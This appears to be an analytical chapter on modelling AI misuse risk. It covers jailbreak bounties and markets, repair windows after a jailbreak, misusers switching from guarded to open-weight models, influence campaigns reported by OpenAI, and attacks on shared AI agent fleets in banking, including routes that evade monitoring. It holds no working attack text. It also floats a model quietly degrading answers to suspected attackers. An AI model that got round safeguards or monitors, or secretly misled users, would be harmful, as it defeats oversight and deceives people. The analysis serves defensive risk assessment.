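Testers' incentives are harder to match to those of real attackers. The safety case relies on large payments for success, and on hiring testers who don't own shares in the company. But someone who finds a jailbreak during a bounty programme may sell it for more elsewhere, and the developer will then record another failed attempt. Clymer and colleagues want developers to buy jailbreaks from black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. This would take some jailbreaks out of circulation, though a seller could still sell the same one to someone else.

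### When one person's jailbreak reaches everyone

Testers working separately measure the effort needed to discover a jailbreak. Once someone publishes one, others only have to find and use it. This is why the expert in the institute's earlier test took 10 minutes, having found and applied a publicly known weakness.

In the example, a public jailbreak would raise the expected number of successes from 0.9 per year back to 2.3. It would help all the novices at once, but the risk formula treats each attempt as independent. After release, misusers can use the first jailbreak that anyone shares, including hobbyists who don't want to hurt anybody, so the average time testers take to find one is the wrong number to use.

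Clymer and colleagues assume that people may share jailbreaks. Their developer keeps testing throughout the model's life, and testers may search the internet for jailbreaks that others have found. If someone publishes a jailbreak, the developer sees a sudden fall in the time testers need to get past the safeguards. But the developer can miss a jailbreak that circulates only in a private group, which may include the people the developer most worries about.

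### Repair within a month

The safety case gives the developer one month to repair its safeguards or restrict access after it sees the risk rising towards the limit. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices needed time to turn answers into harm. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if someone could cause harm within days.

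In the invented example, a public jailbreak adds 1.4 expected successes per year, so one that lasts a month adds about 0.12. This assumes that misusers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more. But someone who expects a jailbreak to stop working soon has a reason to ask for everything at once, and they keep the answers after the jailbreak is fixed.

Anthropic repaired the safeguards on Fable 5 within a month. It released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted foreigners' access after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine programming,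 and it restored access on 1 July. The jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

The repair took under three weeks, but the people who found the problem had reported it. A criminal would have kept quiet, and the developer's month starts only when it notices the risk. Outsiders may also be unable to confirm that a repair works. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute broke them, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

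Developers also have to decide which jailbreaks to repair first. Anthropic has drafted a scale that adds up four scores: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. None of the scores measures how likely misuse is, but two measure how easily an attacker could obtain and use the jailbreak. Those two scores can change quickly. For example, a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for how easily others can obtain it, but gets the maximum once someone posts it online.

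The safety case is weakest on the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume that a public jailbreak does not change this number, though they warn that some of their assumptions are false and that developers should choose cautious values. The National Research Council criticized the bioterrorism assessment for a similar assumption, that the probabilities of terrorists' choices stayed the same whatever the government did. If a public jailbreak makes an attack look easy, more people may attempt one. Doubling the attempts in the example would raise the expected successes from 2.3 to 4.6 per year. Strong safeguards may deter some people from trying, but others will take their requests to a different model, and a calculation for one developer's assistant will count those requests as harm prevented.

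## How misusers choose among AI models and other tools

The harm that one AI model's safeguards prevent depends on how many misusers switch to alternatives, including doing the work without AI, and on how good those alternatives are.

### A misuser with three routes

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to a misuser and does 100 units of harm to other people. The misuser can use a guarded model, which the developer runs on its own computers behind safeguards, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or no AI. Each route has a chance of success and an attack cost, measured on the same scale as the attack's value to the misuser. The misuser's expected gain is 100 times the chance of success, minus the cost.

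The developer of the guarded model then improves its safeguards. Attacks that use the model now succeed 20% of the time instead of 50%, and cost 20 instead of 10.

| Route | Chance of success | Attack cost | Misuser's expected gain | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model, before | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Guarded model, after | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Open-weight model | 0.4 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
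| No AI | 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

An analyst might find that 70% of past misusers used the guarded model, 20% the open-weight model and 10% no AI, and assume these shares will stay the same. Expected harm per attempt is then 0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 46 before the new safeguards and 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 25 after them. By this estimate, the safeguards prevent almost half the harm.

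But a misuser who always picks the route with the highest expected gain will move from the guarded model to the open-weight one, and expected harm will fall only from 50 to 40. Perfect safeguards on the guarded model would not reduce it further, because this misuser would already be using the open-weight model.

Real misusers probably fall somewhere in between. If a share s of the guarded model's users move to the open-weight model and the rest stay, expected harm is 25 + 14s, which is 32 if half of them move and 39 if they all do. Some may also give up, as many offenders did in the studies of ordinary crime. If all of the guarded model's users gave up, expected harm would be 11, so the analyst's estimate of 25 could be too high or too low.

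Strong safeguards can even push a misuser to a tool that is more likely to succeed. Suppose the developer had cut the chance of success only to 36% and left the cost at 10. The misuser's expected gain would be 26, just enough to stay with the guarded model, and expected harm would be 36 instead of the 40 expected with the open-weight model. The open-weight model's higher cost reduces the misuser's gain but not the harm to victims, which depends only on whether the attack succeeds. No developer could measure misusers' gains precisely enough to aim for this result.

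A safeguard that misusers don't notice, like the hidden sensors on the border near Yuma, has a similar advantage. If a model quietly gave suspected attackers less useful answers, they might keep using it. But the model would also mislead any honest user it wrongly suspected.

### How far open-weight models trail

A misuser's choice depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind guarded ones. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading guarded ones and noted that the gap had shortened. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

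Developers can try to build safeguards into an open-weight model before they release it. One method, called unlearning, aims to remove harmful knowledge from a trained model, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Filtering harmful topics out of the original training data seems more durable. Bengio and colleagues consider the protections for open-weight models immature overall.

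Safeguards are most valuable on the newest models because open-weight models lag some months behind. Suppose a developer builds a model that, without safeguards, would raise the chance of success to 80% at a cost of 10. Releasing it unguarded would raise expected harm to 80 units per attempt. With safeguards as strong as those in the table, expected harm would be 40, even though every misuser would switch to the open-weight model. The safeguards would therefore prevent 40 units per attempt, four times as much as in the earlier example.

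Once an open-weight model can also raise the chance of success to 80%, the same safeguards no longer prevent any attacks, because misusers can switch to the open-weight model and do just as well. Until then, software companies can fix the flaws that the new model makes easy to find, and governments can prepare for other kinds of attack.

The lag also matters more for some tasks than others. In one fraud that OpenAI exposed, criminals in Cambodia posed as lawyers and mostly used ChatGPT to translate their messages. An older model or a bilingual accomplice could do that nearly as well. But a misuser who needs help with an unfamiliar scientific problem may have no good substitute for the newest model.

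### Campaigns that combined several tools

Company reports of real misuse show that people combine AI with other tools, but seldom show why they chose one tool over another. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The staff seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves, while the operators used ChatGPT for other work, such as creating fake leaked documents and writing scripts for audio recordings. Some of the operators' false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

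The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that AI made some of the work easier.

That suggests influence campaigns can do fairly well without AI. The results of a Russian campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) support this. Its operators generated seven posts for the social network X from a single request, and OpenAI found six of them online. One drew more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another drew 57 from an account with 827, so the audience probably mattered more than the AI. A safeguard that stopped the operators from generating posts would still have left them with that audience.

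The operators may have planned from the start to use people for research and ChatGPT for forgeries, so none of this is evidence that they switched from one to the other. In another campaign, a user asked ChatGPT to write instructions for Gemini, Google's AI model, which then apparently produced the images. Both models have safeguards, and OpenAI's report doesn't describe a refusal that might have led the user to combine them.

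### A refused plan that went ahead

The closest thing to a recorded switch began in October 2025, when a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report followed much of the original plan, and OpenAI found online posts with a hashtag from the report.

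The refusal therefore did not stop the campaign. But the user had already brought a detailed draft, so the team may have used it without help from another model. The user also claimed that teams in the same province had tried the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. One account that used the campaign's hashtag posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated, and they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. This is some evidence that the campaign used another AI tool for pictures, but the request ChatGPT had refused was for help with planning.

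The campaign achieved little. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular cartoon had 108. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The companies' defences may have limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

The user's return to ChatGPT also shows that misusers can choose a tool for each task instead of one for the whole campaign. Planning an attack on a politician looks harmful, but editing a progress report may not. If a guarded model refuses two of an attack's ten tasks, the misuser needs a substitute only for those two. In that case, comparing whole routes, as in the invented example, exaggerates the difficulty of leaving the guarded model.

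### Evidence that misusers use unguarded models

Hackers are using open-weight models in real attacks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined software built for red teams with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to AI models through an API, the connection through which one program uses another. The model may still refuse a buyer's requests, but banning one reseller's account will not necessarily stop the buyer.

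The NCSC's account shows which routes hackers use, but not whether they first tried a model with safeguards. They may have picked open-weight models because these were cheap. The centre added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave the typical attacker no new capability. A model some months out of date may be adequate for such attacks.

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse provide stronger evidence that misusers favour models without safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such images. But this shows only which tools people ended up using, and many may never have tried a model with safeguards.

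Some misusers seem to find guarded models worth considerable extra effort. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the Russian operators in Latin America hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), although they could have downloaded an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that tried to use OpenAI's models again a year after the company exposed the group's campaign. The group also made videos with other companies' tools.

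But OpenAI's reports are a biased sample, because the company mostly sees misusers who use its own models. Anyone who left for good after one refusal would be missing from later reports. To measure switching, researchers would need to follow the same people across several models, or compare misuse of other models before and after one developer changed its safeguards. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 might have allowed such a comparison if other developers had counted harmful requests during those weeks. But the model had been out for only three days, so few misusers could have come to depend on it.

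### Choice in risk models, rules and company policies

Without good evidence about switching, analysts have to make an assumption. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, contains nine models of AI-assisted attacks, each of which divides an attack into steps. Human experts and AI models playing experts estimate how a higher score on tests of hacking ability would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage.

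The number of attackers can therefore grow as AI improves. But the estimates depend on the AI's capability, not its safeguards. An analyst could represent a new safeguard as a fall in capability, but would then have to estimate separately how many attackers would switch to another model. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues similarly holds the number of attempts fixed when safeguards change.

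Developers of the most capable AI models can voluntarily follow the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (July 2025) to show that they comply with EU law. Developers who sign it agree to write and model scenarios for each serious risk they identify, and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They also agree to use safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The chapter thus treats misusers as people who adapt to the safeguards on one model, but it does not prescribe a way to calculate how many would go to a different model. One developer could assume that each model keeps a fixed share of misusers, and another could assume that everyone switches.

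Companies have considered rivals' models more directly. At least 12 had published safety frameworks by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These policies set out the tests and safeguards a company will use as its models become more capable. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic included a similar exception in its October 2024 policy, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the total risk. In its February 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which requires comparing the model with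 the tools people already have.

These policies account for what misusers could get elsewhere but give no method for estimating how many would go there. The invented example shows why OpenAI's condition about overall risk matters. Suppose the guarded model has the better safeguards, and its developer considers removing them because an open-weight model is available. Misusers would return to the developer's model, and expected harm would rise from 40 to 50. Removing the safeguards would add no expected harm only if the open-weight model gave misusers at least as good a chance of success as the developer's model without safeguards.

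Another problem arises when several developers reason this way about one another. Suppose the second-best route in the example is a rival developer's model, which the rival could also guard. If the first developer improves its safeguards, misusers switch to the rival's model and expected harm falls from 50 to 40. If the rival then improves its safeguards too, misusers do without AI and expected harm falls to 30. But while the first model's safeguards are weak, better safeguards on the rival's model prevent no harm, because misusers don't use it. A rival that considers only the present situation will therefore conclude that its own safeguards are useless.

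### Whether substitutes justify weaker safeguards

Safeguards harm honest users when they block harmless requests, and the argument for reducing that harm is stronger when misusers can switch to other tools. If the improved safeguards in the example did 15 units of harm to honest users for each attempted attack, an analyst who assumed fixed shares would still recommend them, because they would appear to prevent 21 units. Against misusers who always pick the best route, they would prevent only 10, so the developer would do better without them.

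Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that restricting individual models does little once capable open-weight models are widely available. They want developers to build AI agents that can attack computer systems, confine them to closely monitored test networks, and use the results to build better defences. They think that if developers avoid offensive skills altogether, defenders will be unable to predict how attackers will use AI.

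The argument is strongest for criminals who attack thousands of targets and need only a few successes, because they can make up for a weaker model by trying more often. In the example, switching to the open-weight model cuts expected harm per attempt from 50 to 40, but if the criminal makes 25% more attempts, total harm returns to its original level. An attacker who gets only one chance, perhaps because a failure would alert the police, cannot do this.

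But Zhuo and colleagues also observe that organisations that offer their models only through an API generally release more powerful ones. The researchers' argument therefore applies best to attacks that open-weight models can already support. The argument is a poor reason to release a more capable model without safeguards, since misusers would gain abilities they could not yet get elsewhere.

Developers also lose information when misusers leave. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives had used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses. The updates gave OpenAI information about campaigns that had not previously been traced to Russia. If the operatives had written them with a downloaded model, OpenAI would have learned nothing from them. That is a reason to watch suspicious accounts closely, and perhaps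 to delay some bans, but not a good reason to answer dangerous requests, because a developer can learn a good deal from harmless ones, such as requests to edit a report.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that one developer's safeguards can also influence its rivals, because companies adopt safety methods that others have published and compete for employees and customers who value responsible practices. If he is right, better safeguards on one model will eventually make some alternatives less useful to misusers as well. This would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

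In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the quoted passage, Anthropic ties the standard to what its own new models can do and makes no allowance for weaker safeguards elsewhere.

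Delaying a release keeps the new model from misusers as completely as a perfect safeguard would, but it also keeps it from honest users. In the example with the 80% model, withholding it keeps expected harm at 40 as long as nobody else offers anything as useful. Amodei uses a version of the substitution argument against stopping AI development altogether, which he opposes partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Delaying a release is a smaller step, and Anthropic can reverse it once the classifiers are good enough. But if a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime, Anthropic's paying customers can switch to it as easily as the misusers can.

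## AI agents shared across the financial system, by accident and by attack

If most banks settle on the same AI model, a single fault could affect them all at once. The danger is greater when the model runs agents, AI systems that take actions such as making payments. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies financial risk methods to a "fleet" of agents built on one model. Nagaraj and Lee work for the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. They describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

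### A faulty update and a deliberate attack

Nagaraj and Lee separate accidents from attacks by what determines when and where the harm occurs. If a developer sends out a faulty update, the timing has nothing to do with how banks have protected themselves, whereas an attacker looks at those protections before choosing when and where to strike.

In the simplest version of the accident, each agent's harm is

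L = J + ξ

where ξ is harm particular to that agent, with average m. J is a common shock, which equals M for every agent with probability p and is otherwise zero. In a large fleet the ξ terms average out, but the shock does not. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases. If those are the worst 5% and p is no more than 5%, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

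Mp / 0.05 + m

With M = 1, p = 3% and m = 0.15, this is 0.75, compared with an ordinary average of 0.18. Adding more agents does not reduce it.

In an attack, p depends on how hard the attacker tries, so nobody can estimate it from the record of faulty updates. The attacker also chooses where to start. Suppose each compromised agent would infect two others on average. In a large random network, an accident that starts at a random agent reaches about 64% of the fleet on average, because some accidents die out. An attacker who knows where to start reaches about 80%. Dividing the fleet into four isolated parts limits an accident with one starting point to about 20% of the fleet, but an attacker who can break into all four parts still reaches about 80%.

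Agents could also fail in the same way without a faulty update or an attacker. The ECB describes algorithms that learn by trial and error when to withdraw money from a fund. Each default they encounter makes staying invested look worse, so they end up withdrawing too often. Agents trained separately could all learn to do this.

### The attacked risk measure

To calculate the risk from an attack, Nagaraj and Lee first work out what each type of attacker would do. Let π be the defences, including what the agents are allowed to do and how much the defender spends on monitoring. An attacker of type t picks the action a that maximises

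U(a) = λ × E[H(a, π)] − κ(a) − Π(a)

where H is the harm done, λ is how much this type values harm, κ is the cost of the action and Π is the expected penalty from being identified. The result is that type's best response, a*(t, π). The attacked risk measure is then

ρ_atk(π) = max over t in T of ρ( harm under a*(t, π) )

where T is the list of types the defender admits and ρ is a standard risk measure, such as expected shortfall.

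Suppose the list contains a thief, whose best response would do 10 units of harm, and a saboteur, whose best response would do 60. The attacked risk is the larger of the two, 60. It excludes an attack that would do 90 units of harm but suits neither of them. The attacker-defender models of power grids would count that attack if the group could carry it out. Because the measure ignores how likely each type is, it depends heavily on what the defender puts on the list, as Brown and Cox's rule does.

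Nagaraj and Lee also reinterpret a common formula for the worst case, in which analysts consider many possible distributions of losses and subtract a penalty for the implausible ones. They argue that the penalty should be the attack cost when there is an adversary. The attacker's search differed from the reverse stress test at the invented bank in the same way.

But to solve the formula, they assume that the attack cost is proportional to relative entropy, a measure of how far the attacker shifts the distribution away from the ordinary one. This makes the cost depend on plausibility again. If the shocks are normally distributed, moving their average to a scenario gives a relative entropy of half the scenario's squared Mahalanobis distance. At the invented bank, causing the withdrawals-only scenario would then cost an attacker about nine times as much as causing the most likely breaking scenario,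 even though spreading rumours is cheap. Their results on fleet size, detection and prevention do not need this assumption.

### When a larger fleet attracts an attack

Suppose an attacker gains 1 for every agent disrupted, and an attack on the shared model costs 50 however many agents use it. The attacker would lose 10 if 40 agents used the model, but make a net gain of 50 if 100 did. Each bank that adds agents therefore makes the model a more attractive target, which raises the risk for everyone who uses it.

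Nagaraj and Lee assume that the attacker could also choose a smaller target. The shared model is the better choice when the number of agents exceeds

K* = (c + Π − c′ + λv) / (λM)

where c and Π are the cost and expected penalty of attacking the shared model, M is the harm per agent, and c′ and v are the cost and harm of attacking the smaller target. If one bank's own system is worth 10 to the attacker and costs 5 to attack, the threshold in the example rises from 50 to 55. Better security at the model's developer raises it further. At a cost of 120, a fleet of 100 is no longer worth attacking, except to someone who values disruption more highly.

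In a second version, the attacker chooses the probability of success, p, and the cost rises disproportionately as p increases. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative figures, the attacker maximises Kp − 1,000p², so the best choice is p = K/2,000. The table uses the same M and m as the accident above.

| Agents in the fleet | Chance of accident | Harm per agent in worst 5% of cases | Chance of successful attack | Harm per agent in worst 5% of cases |
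|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 0.75 | 1% | 0.35 |
| 60 | 3% | 0.75 | 3% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.75 | 5% | 1.15 |

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that supervisors should limit how many firms rely on one model, or impose a charge that rises with that reliance. They also want supervisors to directly oversee the developers of widely used models.

The result depends on the prize growing with the fleet while the attack cost stays the same. But a developer with more customers can usually afford better security. If each agent added 0.6 to the attack cost, the simple threshold would rise from 50 to 125, and if each added 1 or more, no fleet would be worth attacking.

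Splitting a fleet of AI agents across separate models does not always deter an attacker. If attacking a model costs 50, a fleet worth 80 to the attacker is worth attacking when it runs on one model. It is not worth attacking when it is split into two fleets of 40 on separate models. But if one method works on both models for a total of 70, the attacker still gains 10. Both fleets are also worth attacking if the two models come from smaller developers with weaker security, so that each attack costs only 30.

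### Why past incidents may mislead

Criminals who want money have good reason to avoid attacking a shared model if it is well protected and an attack would bring the police and governments after them. Most recorded incidents would then be smaller attacks on other targets, so a risk manager who ranked scenarios by past frequency would put an attack on the shared model near the bottom.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a saboteur has a 4% chance of succeeding against the shared model and doing 10 units of harm, more than any criminal would do. The worst 2.5% of cases are then all sabotage, whatever the criminals do. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend a reverse stress test to find an attacker's best response that would cause a system-wide failure.

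They say this result holds for any mix of attackers, but it holds only if sabotage is fairly likely. If the probability of sabotage were 0.1%, sabotage would account for only 4% of those worst cases. Someone still has to estimate that probability, and by their own argument, past incidents are little help.

### How detection can redirect an attacker

Nagaraj and Lee argue that better monitoring can increase irreversible harm. Their attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that monitors can detect and one they cannot. The undetectable route is also the one that leads to irreversible harm, such as the corruption of a payment ledger. Each additional unit of effort on a route achieves less than the one before. In their numerical example, the attacker maximises

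e^(−S) × √x + 0.4 × √(1 − x)

where S is spending on detection and x is the share of effort on the detectable route.

| Spending on detection | Effort on undetectable route | Harm by detectable route | Irreversible harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.93 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Raising spending from 0 to 4 more than doubles irreversible harm but cuts total harm by over 60%. This makes things worse overall only if a unit of irreversible harm is at least 3.7 times as bad as a unit of reversible harm, which may well be true for a corrupted ledger.

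The shift happens because the attacker's total effort is fixed. A government unit with a set number of staff might behave this way. But a gang that hires hackers at a fixed price per unit of effort would have no reason to hire more for the undetectable route, because better monitoring elsewhere doesn't make that route more rewarding. If the gang started with the same division of effort, irreversible harm would stay at 0.15 and total harm would fall to about 0.15. The model also leaves out attacks that are easy to detect but impossible to reverse, such as an irrevocable payment that monitors notice too late to stop.

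### Why firms spend too little on prevention

Nagaraj and Lee use "prevention" to mean removing an agent's ability to do something catastrophic, for instance by making payments above a certain size impossible. They find that firms will do too little prevention when trouble at one firm can spread to others.

Suppose two connected banks each face an expected loss of 0.6 without prevention. Each bank can choose a level of prevention from 0 to 1, at a cost of half the square of that level. Each unit saves the bank that pays for it 0.4 and the other bank 0.2. A bank that considers only itself stops at 0.4, where a little more prevention would cost as much as it saved. The best level for the two banks together is 0.6.

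Each bank bears 0.44 in combined expected losses and prevention costs if both choose 0.4, and 0.42 if both choose 0.6. But a bank that moves to 0.6 alone bears 0.46, so neither will move first. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want supervisors to require a minimum level. In a larger network, the shortfall at each firm depends on how many others its problems can reach, directly or through intermediaries, with longer paths counting for less. In their simulation of 200 firms, requiring the jointly best levels reduced expected harm by 39%.

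This part of the chapter has no attacker who responds to the banks' choices. Suppose hackers switch to the less protected bank, so that each unit of prevention still saves the bank that pays for it 0.4 but costs the other bank 0.1. The best level of prevention for the two banks together is then 0.3, and banks acting alone choose more than that. Which effect is larger depends on how easily problems spread and how readily attackers switch. Neither calculation covers the security of the shared model, which is largely up to its developer.

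### Whether only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee's main conclusion is that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce irreversible harm. This follows partly from an assumption in their first chapter that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and they acknowledge that the conclusion weakens if review can. In an earlier simulation in the same chapter, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check.

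Their own figures show how much the assumption matters. In one example, irreversible losses average about $148,000 in the worst 1% of customer sessions, and the bank will accept no more than $2,500. If review is useless, prevention has to remove at least 98.3% of the risk. If review intercepts 90% of these actions, the average falls to $14,800, which is still above the limit, but prevention then has to remove only 83% of what remains.

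The conclusion also depends on what counts as prevention. Nagaraj and Lee include confirmation steps and mandatory delays before a payment becomes final, but many banks would use the term "review" when an employee has to approve a large payment before it is sent. The practical advice is sound because a check has to come before the irreversible step. But employees can approve bad payments by mistake and, unlike a fixed limit, can be persuaded to make exceptions.

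Prevention may do more against attackers than against accidents. If it removes half the ways an agent could cause a catastrophe, an accidental catastrophe becomes half as likely. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a deliberate one becomes only a quarter as likely, because the attack is also less rewarding and the attacker puts half as much effort into it. This assumes the attacker has no other target.

### Data for calibrating the model

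The size of the fleet should be the easiest figure to get. Supervisors could ask firms which models their agents use, what those agents are allowed to do, and how quickly the firms could switch models. For the attack cost, Nagaraj and Lee suggest evidence from red teams and from tests of AI models' hacking ability. Red teams can supply only an upper limit on that cost, and they would have to update it as AI improves. Ransom payments could help in estimating what criminals gain, but they are little help for a government that wants to cause disruption.

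To find out whether detection redirects attackers, researchers would need to follow the same groups before and after monitoring improves. The airport studies could not do this.

To estimate how far trouble would spread, researchers need a map of which agents can send instructions to which others, and experiments on how the agents respond. Nagaraj and Lee report that Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, measured in a controlled setting how heavily AI agents follow one another. Researchers still need to measure how much more heavily agents follow one another under stress. If the increase is large, agents built on different models could fail together, and limiting reliance on any one model would not prevent it.

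A rough estimate of an attack's cost is enough for some decisions. If an attacker gains 1 per agent, a fleet of 400 is worth attacking whether the attack costs 50 or 300. For a fleet of 80, a supervisor would need to know whether the cost is closer to 50 or 100.
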